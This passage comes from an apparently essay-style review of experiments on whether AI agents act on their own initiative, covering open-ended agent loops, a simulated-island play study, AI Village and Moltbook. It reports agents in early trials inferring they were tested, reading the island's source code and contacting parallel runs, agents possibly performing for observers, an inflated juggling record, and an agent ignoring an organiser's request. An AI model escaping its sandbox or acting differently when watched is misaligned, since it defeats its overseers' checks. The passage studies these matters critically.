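| Discouraged repetition | 1.60 |
| Discouraged repetition and inserted a new subject | 3.02 |

Most of the effect came from the new subject. A paragraph break every 300 tokens had no detectable effect, and a phrase that signalled continuity ("And so, as before,") was if anything worse than no interruption. Feeding the model a passage of its own earlier text did not help either. Much of the surprise in these stories therefore came from the person who had written four short openings, although the model supplied the old woman and the cat.

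Ono Filho's corrections to his first version show how easily such logs can be misread. In that version, the judging model credited the story model with sentences that he had inserted. It also scored some copied passages as surprising new developments. The four openings were used in rotation, and the story model often copied what it had written the last time it was given the same one, but the judging model received only the preceding 600 tokens. In passages that were not copied, the interruption still raised surprise, by 1.19 points instead of 1.42, but its effect on how well a passage connected distant ideas fell from 2.37 points to 0.71. As whole documents, the interrupted stories read like a series of fresh starts.

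One independent researcher ran this experiment, using ten opening sentences. An agent with tools may do better, because the files it reads and the errors it encounters can also interrupt it, but these interruptions make the source of its ideas harder to trace. If the drawing program switches from cards to lighthouses just after an error message or a customer's email, the designer should first check whether that message or email prompted the change.

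### What starts each system and keeps it going

| Study | What starts it | What the set-up favours | What keeps it going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szeider | A system prompt | Exploring something | Software feeds each cycle's output into the next |
| Nachkov and colleagues | A step that requires a task | Curiosity, and tasks that code can solve | Software begins another run |
| Ou | An instruction to decide what to do | Building software | A restart after every round |
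| Kwon and Zou | A few neutral words or symbols | Continuing a document | The model writes until it ends the text or reaches a limit |
| Anthropic | A message granting freedom | Conversation with another AI | Each copy has to answer the other |
| Ono Filho | One sentence of a story | Continuing the story | Software blocks the end of the text |

A prompt or a piece of software started every one of these models, so any evidence of self-initiated action has to be in the content of their output. The set-up partly explains that content too. Szeider's agents had a database, an operator and an instruction to explore, so their own situation was the most obvious thing to explore. Ou's agents had a computer and wrote programs. When two copies of Claude talk without an assigned topic, they have little in common to discuss except being Claude.

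The set-up can't fully explain the models' output, because OpenAI's models built projects under the same prompt that led Opus to philosophise. Differences between the companies' models also persist when the prompt and the loop change. OpenAI's models produced useful or technical work in Szeider's loop, on Ou's computer and in Kwon and Zou's samples, while Claude models tended towards themes of consciousness, emergence and self-organisation, whether alone or in pairs. The dispute is over what to call these persistent tendencies.

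### A training default or a settled preference?

The case for calling it a training default is that the themes differ by company, related models share them, they often match material that is common in training data, and they change when a company trains a new model. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found direct evidence that later training can shift a model's general outlook. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a questionnaire about the world before and after Meta trained it to be an assistant, and the assistant version described the world as less good, less safe and less alive.

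On the other hand, stability is what we would expect from a settled preference. If a man spends every free Saturday fishing, his friends conclude that he likes fishing. A preference that comes from training can still be real, just as the keeper's daughter's taste was her own even though she grew up among lighthouses. Anthropic also found some signs of preference when Claude Opus 4 chose between pairs of tasks. The model tended to choose open tasks such as "Do anything you like" over prescribed ones, and it avoided harmful tasks very consistently.

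So neither side can win by pointing to stability. More runs would measure the habit more precisely, but they would not explain it.

Only observations in which the system could have acted differently favour one side. When Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 transcripts of the blissful conversations, the model described them as joyful, if they involved any experience at all, and concluded that such conversations should continue. Yet copies that were free to leave usually did so before the bliss began. They may have valued the philosophical discussion and not the bliss, but then the most striking part of the transcripts is not evidence of what Claude prefers.

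A better experiment would first test whether the prompt invited the output, by rewording it and allowing the agent to stop. Szeider's prompt, for example, could drop "explore" and the mentions of cycles. The experiment would also vary the loop by changing the messages that tell the agent to continue and, for models in conversation, their partners. If a theme disappears when the agent may stop, it was probably a way of filling time. These changes can rule out an invitation in the prompt or an effect of the loop, but they can't rule out a firm habit, which would persist through all of them.

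To separate a habit from a preference, the experimenter has to change what the activity achieves or how many resources it uses. She could leave an excellent Game of Life on the computer before the agent starts. An agent acting from habit would probably build another one, while an agent that wanted the program to exist would have no reason to. An agent that enjoyed the building itself might also start again, so the experimenter would need to vary the resources too. She could give the agent a fixed amount of computing time and make the Game of Life use twice as much of it as other projects, then three times as much. An agent with a preference should gradually build the program less as it uses more time, and should switch sooner when a good alternative is available. If a habit is unaffected by the increase, the agent would keep building the same program until its time ran out.

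Even a preference that passed these tests would fall short of self-government, since people have many preferences they never examine. The experimenter could test whether the agent examines its preference by giving it a good reason to change, such as evidence that its last ten projects were nearly identical and that nobody, including the agent itself in later rounds, had ever used them. A model trained to please might drop the Game of Life at once, as Nachkov and colleagues' agent dropped its textbook exercises, so she should also give bad reasons in some runs and see whether the agent can tell them from good ones. She should also check whether a change lasts after she clears the context and leaves the agent only its own notes.

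## The island experiment and the criteria for animal play

Biologists face the designer's problem whenever an animal does something that seems useless to it. For decades, according to *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters*, they identified play by judging whether an animal seemed to be having fun, which led them to see play in very human terms. In *The Genesis of Animal Play* (2005), Gordon Burghardt set out five stricter criteria that an observer can check in any species. They are also a useful standard for the MIT study by Cloos and colleagues, in which AI agents spent thirty hours on a simulated island without an assigned task.

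### Burghardt's criteria and the rolling bees

| Criterion for play | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The behaviour is not fully functional in the setting where it occurs | Getting food, mates or shelter |
| It is voluntary, spontaneous or rewarding in itself | Working for some other reward |
| Its form differs from that of functional behaviour | Ordinary feeding or mating movements |
| The animal repeats it, but not in a rigid form | One-off accidents and habitual tics |
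| It begins when the animal is relaxed | Pacing and rocking in stressed zoo animals |

In *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) tested bumble bees against all five criteria. During an earlier experiment, researchers had noticed that bees on their way to food often rolled balls that they could easily have walked around. The team connected a nest to a small arena with a clear path to food at the far end. Nine loose wooden balls lay on one side of the path and nine balls were stuck to the floor on the other, so a bee had to leave the path to reach a ball.

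The team filmed 45 tagged bees for three hours a day over 18 days and counted 910 ball rolls. To exclude stumbles, they counted a roll only if the bee approached the ball head-on, got on top of it and turned it for at least 0.4 seconds. Every bee rolled a ball at least once, and one bee did so 117 times.

Much of the study rules out hidden uses for ball rolling. The bees weren't looking for food, because they kept rolling balls after they had found the feeders, and they never bit a ball or extended their tongues towards one. They weren't clearing rubbish out of the nest, because the balls were well outside it and the bees rolled them in all directions. The males didn't mistake the balls for females either, because they rolled balls 330 times and never tried to mate with one.

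The best evidence that rolling was rewarding in itself came from a separate experiment with 42 bees. For two days, the bees had to walk through a coloured chamber to reach their food. The researchers alternated between a blue chamber and a yellow one every twenty minutes, and only one of the colours contained balls. They then let each bee choose between the two chambers, both empty. The bees tended to choose the colour in which they had found balls. They also generally preferred yellow, but this can't explain the result, because half of them had found their balls in the blue chamber.

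The other criteria were easier to check. Bees don't rotate objects when they handle flowers, and they get faster at handling flowers with practice but didn't get faster at rolling balls. Individual rolls lasted from 0.4 to 31 seconds, so the behaviour wasn't rigid. The bees had constant access to food and nobody handled them during the experiment, though Galpayage Dona and colleagues could not rule out that the bees rolled balls because they had too little else to do in the laboratory.

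The researchers had to think of each possible purpose for the bees' ball-rolling and show that the behaviour didn't fit it before they could call it purposeless. The designer would have to do the same for a machine's output. Play is also a low standard for autonomy. A bee that rolls a ball for its own sake has started something nobody asked for, but few people would say it has examined its values.

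### Thirteen agents on an island

Cloos and colleagues put a coding assistant, Anthropic's Claude Code running the model Claude Opus 4.7, in control of a body on an island they had built. The island had platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire, as well as twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and it had no scoring system. The agent, which they called Eko, received no images. It read a list of every object's name, position and shape, and it acted by sending commands to move, stop, jump, pick up, place and throw. When the rock hit something hard enough, extra cubes appeared, a feature the researchers had hidden for agents to discover.

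Thirteen copies of Eko ran separately for thirty hours each. Each time the software cleared an agent's context, it also returned every object to its starting place, so only the agent's notes lasted longer than an hour. Nobody intervened during the runs.

The runs began identically but soon diverged. Agent 9 climbed the Spire in its second hour, spelled its name in cubes in its fourth, and later tried basketball and bowling, then constellations. Eight of the thirteen agents reached the top of the Spire, one of them only in the final hour. Some agents spent part of their time doing nothing. After building a spiral galaxy, agent 9 wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge, then replied with a single dot to each automatic message prompting it to continue.

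Agent 12 spent most of its run arranging cubes into pictures on the ground. Its notes suggest that it did so because it mistakenly believed there was little else to do. It had recorded as "verified" that jumping barely lifted it off the ground, and it advised its future self that climbing was a dead end. It never got onto a platform, although the other agents did by combining a jump with a move. Someone who saw only the pictures could not tell whether agent 12 had made this mistake or simply preferred drawing.

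### Four signatures of play

Cloos and colleagues compared what they saw with accounts of play by Burghardt, the historian Johan Huizinga and others, and identified four recurring patterns:

- *Self-made rules.* Agent 1 built a monument and placed eight cubes around it. It then set itself the challenge of going all the way round by hopping from cube to cube without touching the ground.
- *Repetition with variation.* Agent 12 made a ground picture in each of 25 consecutive sessions. It began by reading a list of its earlier pictures and chose something that was missing, such as a sailboat to accompany an anchor.
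- *Make-believe.* Agent 10 laid out twelve blocks as a clock face. When the real time reached 16:00, it went to stand at four o'clock as the hour hand.
- *Activity for its own sake.* Agent 10 also cancelled its own juggling record because the catches weren't genuine, then tried again under stricter rules.

The juggling episode is the most informative of these. Agent 10 wrote a program to throw two blocks straight up and catch them in turn. After ten apparently perfect cycles, it built a "Juggler's Monument" to celebrate, and later it tried for fifty. The program reported fifty successes in 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall, so the agent realised that something was wrong. On most throws, its program had been grabbing the block again within a fraction of a second of releasing it.

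Throwing out the record is good evidence of goal-directedness, since an agent whose only goal was a high reported number would have had no reason to do it. It is weaker evidence that the agent was juggling for its own sake, because an agent that needed reliable notes for some later purpose would have done the same. The audit may also be a habit from the agent's usual work as a coding assistant, which requires noticing when test results are implausibly good.

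Press reports more readily attributed feelings to the agents in such episodes. One agent lost the ring, the rock and a cube in the ocean, then built a memorial from four blocks, walked around it and stood in the middle. The Ukrainian report *ШІ лишили на віртуальному острові без завдань і правил*, from 24tv.ua, says the agent saw the lost objects as dead friends. The memorial is impressive make-believe, but a language model is trained on many descriptions of memorials and could build one without mourning.

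### Scoring the play

Cloos and colleagues compared the models by having another language model, Claude Opus 5, judge them. Each time, it read one run from each of Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7, with the models' names removed, and rated every episode from 0 to 100 on each signature. Worked examples defined the scale. For self-made rules, 0 means simply moving a ball towards a target, 50 means insisting that the ball bounce exactly three times before each attempt, and 100 means creating a complete system of boundaries, lines and restarts. The judge was told to count only actions in the simulated world, so that an agent couldn't raise its score by writing playfully.

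Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku on every signature. However, each agent's score is the sum over all the episodes it completed in ten hours, so it depends on both how playful the agent was and how much it got done. If two agents' episodes were equally playful but one agent completed five times as many, that agent would score five times as high. Some of the gap between Opus and Haiku may therefore reflect ability.

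The scale for activity pursued for its own sake instead measures how readily a person changes goals. Its top example is someone who sets out to build a tower, builds a second one instead of going higher, and connects the two into a bridge. Builders with a practical purpose also change their plans, so a high score doesn't show that an activity was pursued for its own sake. A useful check would be to have the judge score transcripts of agents working on assigned tasks. If it found as much play in those, the scores would be weak evidence of what agents do when they are free.

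### What the agents learned

After the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each of the thirteen agents four tasks, with an hour and a fresh island for each task. Thirteen new agents with the same model but empty memory files did the same tasks.

| Task | Agents with 30 hours' experience | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
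| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar overall, but two managed only 4 blocks | Similar overall, and all managed more than 4 blocks |

The island starts with twelve cubes, enough for two five-block towers, so anyone who built a third had to make more cubes by throwing the rock. If experience made no difference, a gap as large as 8 against 2, in either direction, would occur by chance about 4% of the time. For such a small experiment, this is reasonably good evidence, and the results of the other tasks mostly point the same way.

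To confirm that the improvement came from the agents' notes, Cloos and colleagues edited the files of three agents and ran each version five times. When they deleted every mention of the rock technique from agent 2's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other three tasks stayed the same. Agent 7 had wrongly noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When they deleted this note, agent 7 built taller towers.

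Six of the agents discovered that a block thrown during a jump inherits the jump's speed and goes much higher than one thrown from the ground, which the designers hadn't known. Agent 9 also predicted that a block thrown on the way down would fall short, and confirmed this by testing it. Without its notes on this technique, agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to get a block onto the Spire. But in the other Spire task, it put more objects there without the notes, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand, which was slower but more dependable.

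The researchers used OpenAI's Codex to write the code for the island, and Codex added the rule about inherited speed without being told to. The agents' discovery of the rule is therefore weaker support for Lovelace's critics than it seems, since the designers could have learned of it by reading their own software. The agents still deserve credit for finding it by experiment, because the sandbox kept them from seeing the code.

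The tests show that thirty hours on the island made the agents more capable, but not whether they needed to play, because the newcomers had no experience of any kind. To find out, the researchers would need a third group that spent the thirty hours on assigned exercises, and perhaps a fourth that was told to map the island's physics. If the players did at least as well as those groups, it would be much more plausible that playing had some special value. These controls are affordable, since the computing for all the runs in the study cost about $8,000.

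### Did the instructions invite the play?

The agents had no task, but their instructions encouraged curiosity. Each agent had a file called SOUL.md, which contained the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily," and described the agent as loving to explore and learn new things. The system prompt included an instruction to adopt this persona. An agent that wanders about trying things could therefore just be following its instructions.

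Cloos and colleagues tested this by running five more Claude agents without the file and with a system prompt that contained little more than the locations of the workspace and the island. They found no clear difference in the range of activities. This is the most important control in the study because it makes it unlikely that the persona caused the variety. However, five agents are too few to detect a moderate difference, and the comparison covers which activities the agents took up, not how playfully they did them.

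The control also left some invitations in place. When an agent stopped, the software still replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The memory files still came with instructions, including one to record techniques, label unverified ideas as hypotheses, and note what would confirm or refute each one. In Infobae's *Una IA construyó templos y rituales propios* (2026), Antonio Norelli, who led the conceptual side of the study, remarks on how scientific Eko's attitude is, but some of that attitude was already in the memory files' instructions.

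The hourly reset, which cleared the agent's context and tidied the cubes, may have mattered even more. Cloos and colleagues introduced it because agents became less active after a few hours without one and often fell into idling loops. Ono Filho's stories collapsed in much the same way without interruptions. The study therefore can't show that an agent left alone for thirty hours would keep finding new things to do, and the early trials suggest it wouldn't.

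In the early trials, before the researchers isolated the agents properly, some agents inferred from the surrounding folders that somebody was testing them and began to write notes about what the test might be. Others read the island's source code or found parallel runs and interacted with them. The agents needed to be isolated for security, and also because an agent that suspects it is being watched might perform for its observers.

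### Other models on the same island

Five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex and five running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code got the full instructions, including the curious persona, but did much less with them than the Claude agents did. Only one Codex agent recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded making a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten recorded reaching the Spire. The Codex agents spent more of their time resting and working on their files than the Claude agents did.

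Claude agents did many different things with or without the persona, while other agents did few things even with it. So the persona does not explain the variety. The model probably explains much of it, although each model also ran in its own company's assistant software. We would expect this pattern from a training default, and it fits the results of Szeider and Ou, whose agents had habits that differed by company. Like those habits, the tendency toward variety could still be a real preference.

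### Games people already play

Although the island was unfamiliar, the agents' activities were strikingly human. They played basketball and bowling, and they built a Christmas tree, a sundial and Orion. All of these are common in the text from which language models learn. Sözcü's *Yapay zekâ ajanını ıssız bir adada 30 saat boyunca tek başına bıraktılar*, a Turkish newspaper report, cautions that the agents may only be applying patterns from their training, and that setting their own goals does not prove they have human-like curiosity or motivation.

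Cloos and colleagues answer that memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, because the island did not exist during training and what the agents learned there improved their later performance. Cloos goes further in the Czech television report *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti* (ČT24), where he regards the improvement as causal evidence that Eko's activity shares some basic mechanisms with human and animal play, not just a surface resemblance.

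The first part of this answer is convincing. No training text contained the route up the Spire, so the agents must have worked it out. But the doubt is mainly about where the wish to climb came from, and learning the route doesn't show that. Someone who has read many stories about mountaineers may head for the nearest peak out of habit and still have to find her own way up. Cloos's stronger claim also needs the missing comparison with agents that gained their experience by other means, because practice improves performance whether or not it is play.

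In 24tv.ua's account, Daniela Rus, another co-author, defends the word "play" by describing play as behaviour that seeks novelty and satisfies curiosity. The agents clearly did something of this sort. But by this broad definition, a robot that collects a reward for learning progress also plays, even though an engineer wrote the reward, so the definition doesn't help to decide whether the activity came from the agent.

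The objects' names may have helped prompt the agents' games. Every observation listed a "Ring", a "Peak" and a "Spire", and people throw things through rings and climb peaks. The researchers could repeat the experiment with labels such as "object 7" and shapes that don't suit any familiar sport. If the agents still invented games with rules of their own, it would be harder to trace those games to human ones.

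### Do the agents meet Burghardt's criteria?

The four signatures overlap only partly with Burghardt's five criteria, so the criteria need to be checked separately. Nothing the agents built had any practical use, since nobody scored it and the software cleared it away within the hour. Their building therefore meets the criterion that the behaviour is not fully functional, but it does so too easily. A bee in the arena could have been feeding or mating, and the researchers had to show that it wasn't. Eko doesn't eat or mate, so no arrangement of cubes could have served its survival. If any behaviour is functional for a language model, it is producing what its instructions call for, so building may have been functional for an agent instructed to love exploring.

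Animal play is probably useful as a rule, so the agents' activity could count as play even though the later tests showed that it made them more capable. Burghardt excludes behaviour with an obvious immediate function, and *Social object play between captive bottlenose and Risso's dolphins* gives his wording as "incompletely functional", which leaves room for some benefit. According to *Patterns of object play behaviour and its functional implications*, a study of ravens, playing with objects typically brings no immediate benefit but may help a young animal develop skills in foraging or using tools. The otter study adds that play uses energy and risks injury, so natural selection should favour it only if it brings a significant benefit. An animal doesn't have to play for the sake of that benefit. A kitten may become a better hunter by pouncing on leaves, even if that isn't why it pounces.

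Usefulness counts against play only when it is the reason for the activity, which may sometimes have been the case on the island. According to the instructions in the memory file, the file was meant to guide future behaviour. Agent 9 was arguably doing research when it threw blocks at different speeds and recorded how high they went. Galpayage Dona and colleagues draw a similar line between play and exploration. Exploration should fall off quickly once an animal has investigated an object, but the bees rolled more balls over the first few days before losing interest.

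The evidence that the agents on the island learned and the evidence that they played come largely from different activities. The extra towers depended on knowing what the rock does, and the quick throws depended on knowing about jumps. Agents such as agent 9 learned both by experiment. Standing in a ring of blocks as the hour hand is a much better example of play than these experiments, but nobody has shown that it made the agent better at anything.

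The criterion that play is voluntary or rewarding in itself is harder to apply. Software started every session and prompted the agents to go on, but some rested for long stretches by replying with a dot, so building was voluntary in a modest sense. It is unknown whether building was rewarding, because the island study has no counterpart to the bee study's coloured chambers. The researchers could give each agent some sessions on an island with loose cubes and some on one with fixed cubes, then let it choose where to spend its next hour. They would need to swap the islands' names for half of the agents, as the bee researchers swapped the colours.

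Whether play on the island differs in form from serious activity depends on what counts as serious for a coding assistant. Hopping around a monument without touching the ground meets the criterion because it is an odd way to travel when one could walk. Agent 12's Christmas tree is less clear, because the agent built it the way a coding assistant does its ordinary work. It wrote a long program that listed the target positions, planned routes around blocks already in place, and handled failed attempts.

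The criterion the agents meet best is repetition without rigidity. Agent 12 kept returning to ground pictures without settling on one, and agent 1 developed a simple game of catch into several kinds of juggling over twenty hours. The reset and the memory files helped, because the agents had to fill the cleared island again and a list of past pictures made it easy to pick a new one. The bees also had help, since the researchers put the balls back every day.

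Burghardt's requirement that the animal be relaxed has no real equivalent for an agent. Biologists need it to separate play from the repetitive movements of distressed animals. As far as anyone can tell, an agent isn't hungry or afraid of predators, so it meets the requirement by default. The closest equivalent to a caged bear's pacing is an agent's idling loop, which the researchers designed the experiment to prevent. However, an agent with a file describing it as easily bored and a program that keeps prompting it to continue is arguably not in an especially relaxed setting.

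The agents therefore clearly meet only the criterion of repetition. They meet two others because they have no bodily needs, and feasible experiments could test whether they meet the remaining two. "Play-like" is a reasonable description of the behaviour, and Cloos and colleagues use it in their more cautious passages. They also say that they describe the behaviour but have not identified its mechanisms.

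### Which kinds of autonomy the study bears on

The study's design established supervisory independence, because nobody directed, approved or corrected the agents for thirty hours. Their behavior is also strong evidence of goal-directedness. After failing to reach the Spire, agents found another way up and succeeded, and agent 10 gave up a record when the record turned out not to be its goal. Neither result depends on whether the activity was play. An agent ordered to climb the Spire could have been just as persistent.

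The island experiment is better evidence of self-initiated action than a lighthouse among greeting cards, because the researchers know every word of the instructions and removing the most suspicious part had little effect. No one asked for a clock face or a circuit of eight cubes. But a program started each session, and the contrast with GPT-5.5 and Kimi suggests that Claude's willingness to fill an empty hour with games may be a default from its training. Cloos told ČT24 that agents can now make decisions without people telling them exactly what to do, but that this doesn't mean they always do so of their own will.

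The evidence on open-endedness is thin. Cloos and colleagues counted how many kinds of activity each agent had tried over time, but they used a fixed list, so the count could never exceed the length of that list. A better test would have people watch ten hours of a run and try to predict the eleventh. Viewers of agent 12 would probably soon learn to expect another familiar shape made of twelve cubes, even if they couldn't say which. The throwing technique did teach the designers something about the island.

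The closest thing to self-government is the juggling audit, in which agent 10 judged its own work, rejected it and tightened its rules. That would meet part of Jennings's standard for creative autonomy, though a trained habit of checking code could explain it. To show more self-government, an agent would have to question whether juggling was worth doing, or whether its notes about its abilities were correct. Agent 12 had instructions to rewrite any belief it found to be false and thirty hours to test its note about climbing, but the note was still there at the end.

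## Agents in public use and who starts the action

Cloos and colleagues knew their agents' full instructions. People who observe agents in ordinary use rarely do, but they can watch far more agents, and those agents do work that somebody cares about. If agents often started things on their own, these observers should see some sign of it.

### How long agents work without a person

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, the coding assistant that also controlled the island agents. It also uses a sample of about a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers built on its models.

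Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks it partly reflects users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks.

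By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking every step.

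The agent also stopped by itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so these questions may not count as self-initiated actions, even though nobody requested them.

All these figures measure supervisory independence, not who chose the task, because a user's message starts the turn whether it lasts 45 seconds or 45 minutes. Anthropic also had Claude rate the customers' agents for autonomy from 1 to 10. In one of the highest-rated groups, at 8.0, agents routinely checked whether a computer system was working, prompted by a *heartbeat*, a timer that wakes an agent at intervals. These checks run unsupervised, but a person presumably set the timer and decided what to check.

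A person appeared to be involved in 73% of actions by customers' agents. Anthropic calls this an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected a person who wasn't there, although people may also have reviewed some work later, where Anthropic could not see it. Anthropic also could not reliably link these actions into sessions, which matters more for determining who starts an action. For example, it could see that an agent had sent an email but often could not trace the email to the request that led to it.

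### Agents that choose their own goals

The AI Village is a public project in which agents from several companies each have a computer, internet access and a shared group chat. The organisers usually assign a goal but occasionally let the agents choose. On 8 December 2025, according to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), the instruction was "Each agent: choose your own goal and pursue it!" An organiser asked the agents to pick something entirely new instead of continuing the previous week's forecasting. He also suggested clearing their inboxes as a "side-quest", and mentioned that some had emails from people wanting to get in touch.

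| Agent | What it chose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Philosophical correspondence with people | It kept this up and published reflections on AI identity |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Philosophical correspondence with people | It also published analyses |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | Clearing their inboxes | They built elaborate systems for managing contacts, and the inbox campaigns succeeded |
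| DeepSeek-V3.2 | A live dashboard of the village's activity | It built the dashboard and other useful tools |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Cataloguing supposed computer faults | It changed course when the organiser explained that most of the faults were the agents' own mistakes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cataloguing supposed computer faults | It later spent two and a half days trying to receive one file |

Several of these choices have an obvious source. The GPT agents took up the side-quest in the organiser's message. The Claude agents' letters fit the interest in consciousness that Claude models show elsewhere, but the agents had also read in the same message that people were waiting to hear from them. DeepSeek's dashboard is the best candidate for a self-chosen goal, since nothing in the message suggested it.

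The Gemini agents' catalogue is harder to explain. In its review of 2025, AI Village reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had filled its memory with interface errors during an earlier competition, and then treated each new misclick as another fault. A copy without that memory might not have done this. Gemini 3 Pro joined later and began to do the same, perhaps because the two models share a training default, or perhaps because it was influenced by Gemini 2.5 Pro's messages in the group chat.

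Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the participating models, wrote the summary of the December week, which AI Digest warns may contain inaccuracies. The model concluded that the agents were capable when they worked on productive goals, that the most effective ones built practical tools, and that the agents had trouble telling their own errors from system faults. In their own review, the organisers are more cautious about the whole project. They call the village's events "existence proofs", which show that a behaviour can happen but not how common it is or what causes it, because the village has only one copy of each model, with one set of memories.

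Other free weeks had conditions too. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) describes a week in October when the organiser asked agents not to create documents or spreadsheets and not to report bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made six pieces of computer-generated art. Claude Opus 4.1 first surveyed online courses, but by the third day it was writing a policy framework and a history of the village, despite the request.

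In February 2026, the organiser urged agents "not to sleep, wait, or monitor", according to AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026). Many documented the village itself. They built a time capsule, a handbook and a log of 487 past events, while the newly arrived Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays, mostly about the problems of groups of agents. The opening message may have encouraged this, because it also announced that the village's longest-serving agent was about to retire after 293 days.

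A second account of the same week, AI Digest's *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)* (2026), differs from the first even on the size of the event log, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both. One account puts the log at 413 events by the end of the week's second-to-last day, and the other puts it at 93.

Summaries can also leave out the prompt that explains a project. According to AI Digest's timeline, agents spent a "holiday" in August 2025, when they could do as they pleased, building an environmental data project called the Global Data Mosaic. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, adds that the agents had received a tool for asking people to do physical tasks, along with encouragement to think of uses for it. The Mosaic grew out of a scavenger hunt for human volunteers, which is a fairly natural answer to that request. Without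 this detail, the project looks like a goal the agents chose themselves.

During an earlier holiday, in May 2025, the agents planned an event at which 100 people would celebrate an interactive story, and within days this became the village's official goal. The organisers may have taken the goal from the agents, but members of the public could still post in the group chat at the time, so the idea may have come from a viewer.

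In early 2026 the organisers let the agents elect a leader to choose the week's goal. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!* reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 won, and the agents then built a text-based game. If DeepSeek chose the game, no person set that goal, but the other agents were still assigned it.

Even in free weeks, software starts each session with a prompt that contains the agent's current goal, its memory and recent messages. The organisers eventually added an automatic nudge for idle agents, after Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote that it would make progress and then stopped early. Because the agents don't start their own sessions, only what they do in them can be evidence of self-initiated action, as in the laboratory.

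### Moltbook and its uncertain authors

Moltbook, a discussion site meant only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days its accounts were debating their own consciousness, publishing manifestos against humanity and founding a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Nobody appeared to have asked them to do this. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity."

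It soon became clear that people could have written much of it. Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that security researchers found an unprotected database showing that about 17,000 people controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. Journalists found that the exposed system let anyone post as any agent. A researcher found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

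Li tried to separate posts that agents made on schedule from posts that people prompted. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, software with a heartbeat that wakes an agent every four hours or more to read the site and decide whether to post. An agent that only follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts it whenever she likes will make the intervals uneven. Li measured the unevenness with the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18. Gaps of half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 14 hours have the same average but give about 1.44.

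| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Share of classified accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Ambiguous | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

These shares describe only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. Li had to leave out the other 82%.

Li also looked for the first account to post about each of six themes that had attracted attention. The first accounts to post about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all had irregular timing, and the first anti-human manifesto came from an ambiguous account. Li could not use timing to classify the first accounts for the other two themes, claims of secret languages and the phrase "my human", but the site's instructions to agents contained that phrase. Li concludes that people were behind most of the famous content, since no theme began with a clearly autonomous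 account.

That may well be true, but the timing is weak evidence for it. Only about 15% of classified accounts counted as autonomous, so four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). Li also thinks the first post about consciousness was too sophisticated for an agent to have written unprompted. But copies of Claude Opus 4 turned to consciousness in nearly every open-ended conversation that Anthropic recorded, so we should expect some agents to post about it without any help.

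The method also has trouble with an agent that makes real choices about when to post. An agent might wake every four hours but post only when it finds something worth answering, leaving gaps of 4, 4, 20, 4 and 48 hours. Its coefficient is just over 1, so Li would call it human-influenced. An owner could also choose her agent's religion by writing "you are the prophet of a lobster church" in its personality file, then let the heartbeat trigger its posts. That agent would still count as autonomous because it would post at even intervals.

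Li could not test the method on posts known to be human or automatic, and neither the content of the posts nor the details of the owners' accounts matched the timing categories. The main check uses a security shutdown that cancelled every agent's login. In the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, which Li takes as a sign that people were running them. But Li also reports that the share of autonomous accounts rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes this to heartbeat agents coming back before human operators because the agents needed no manual reconfiguration. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the first result, which Li reads as showing that human-operated accounts returned first.

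Uncertain authorship also affects other research on Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats the site as an "AI-only society" and finds that taking part hardly changed how individual agents wrote. If people prompted a large share of the posts, that result partly reflects what people did.

### Five dollars to spend on anything

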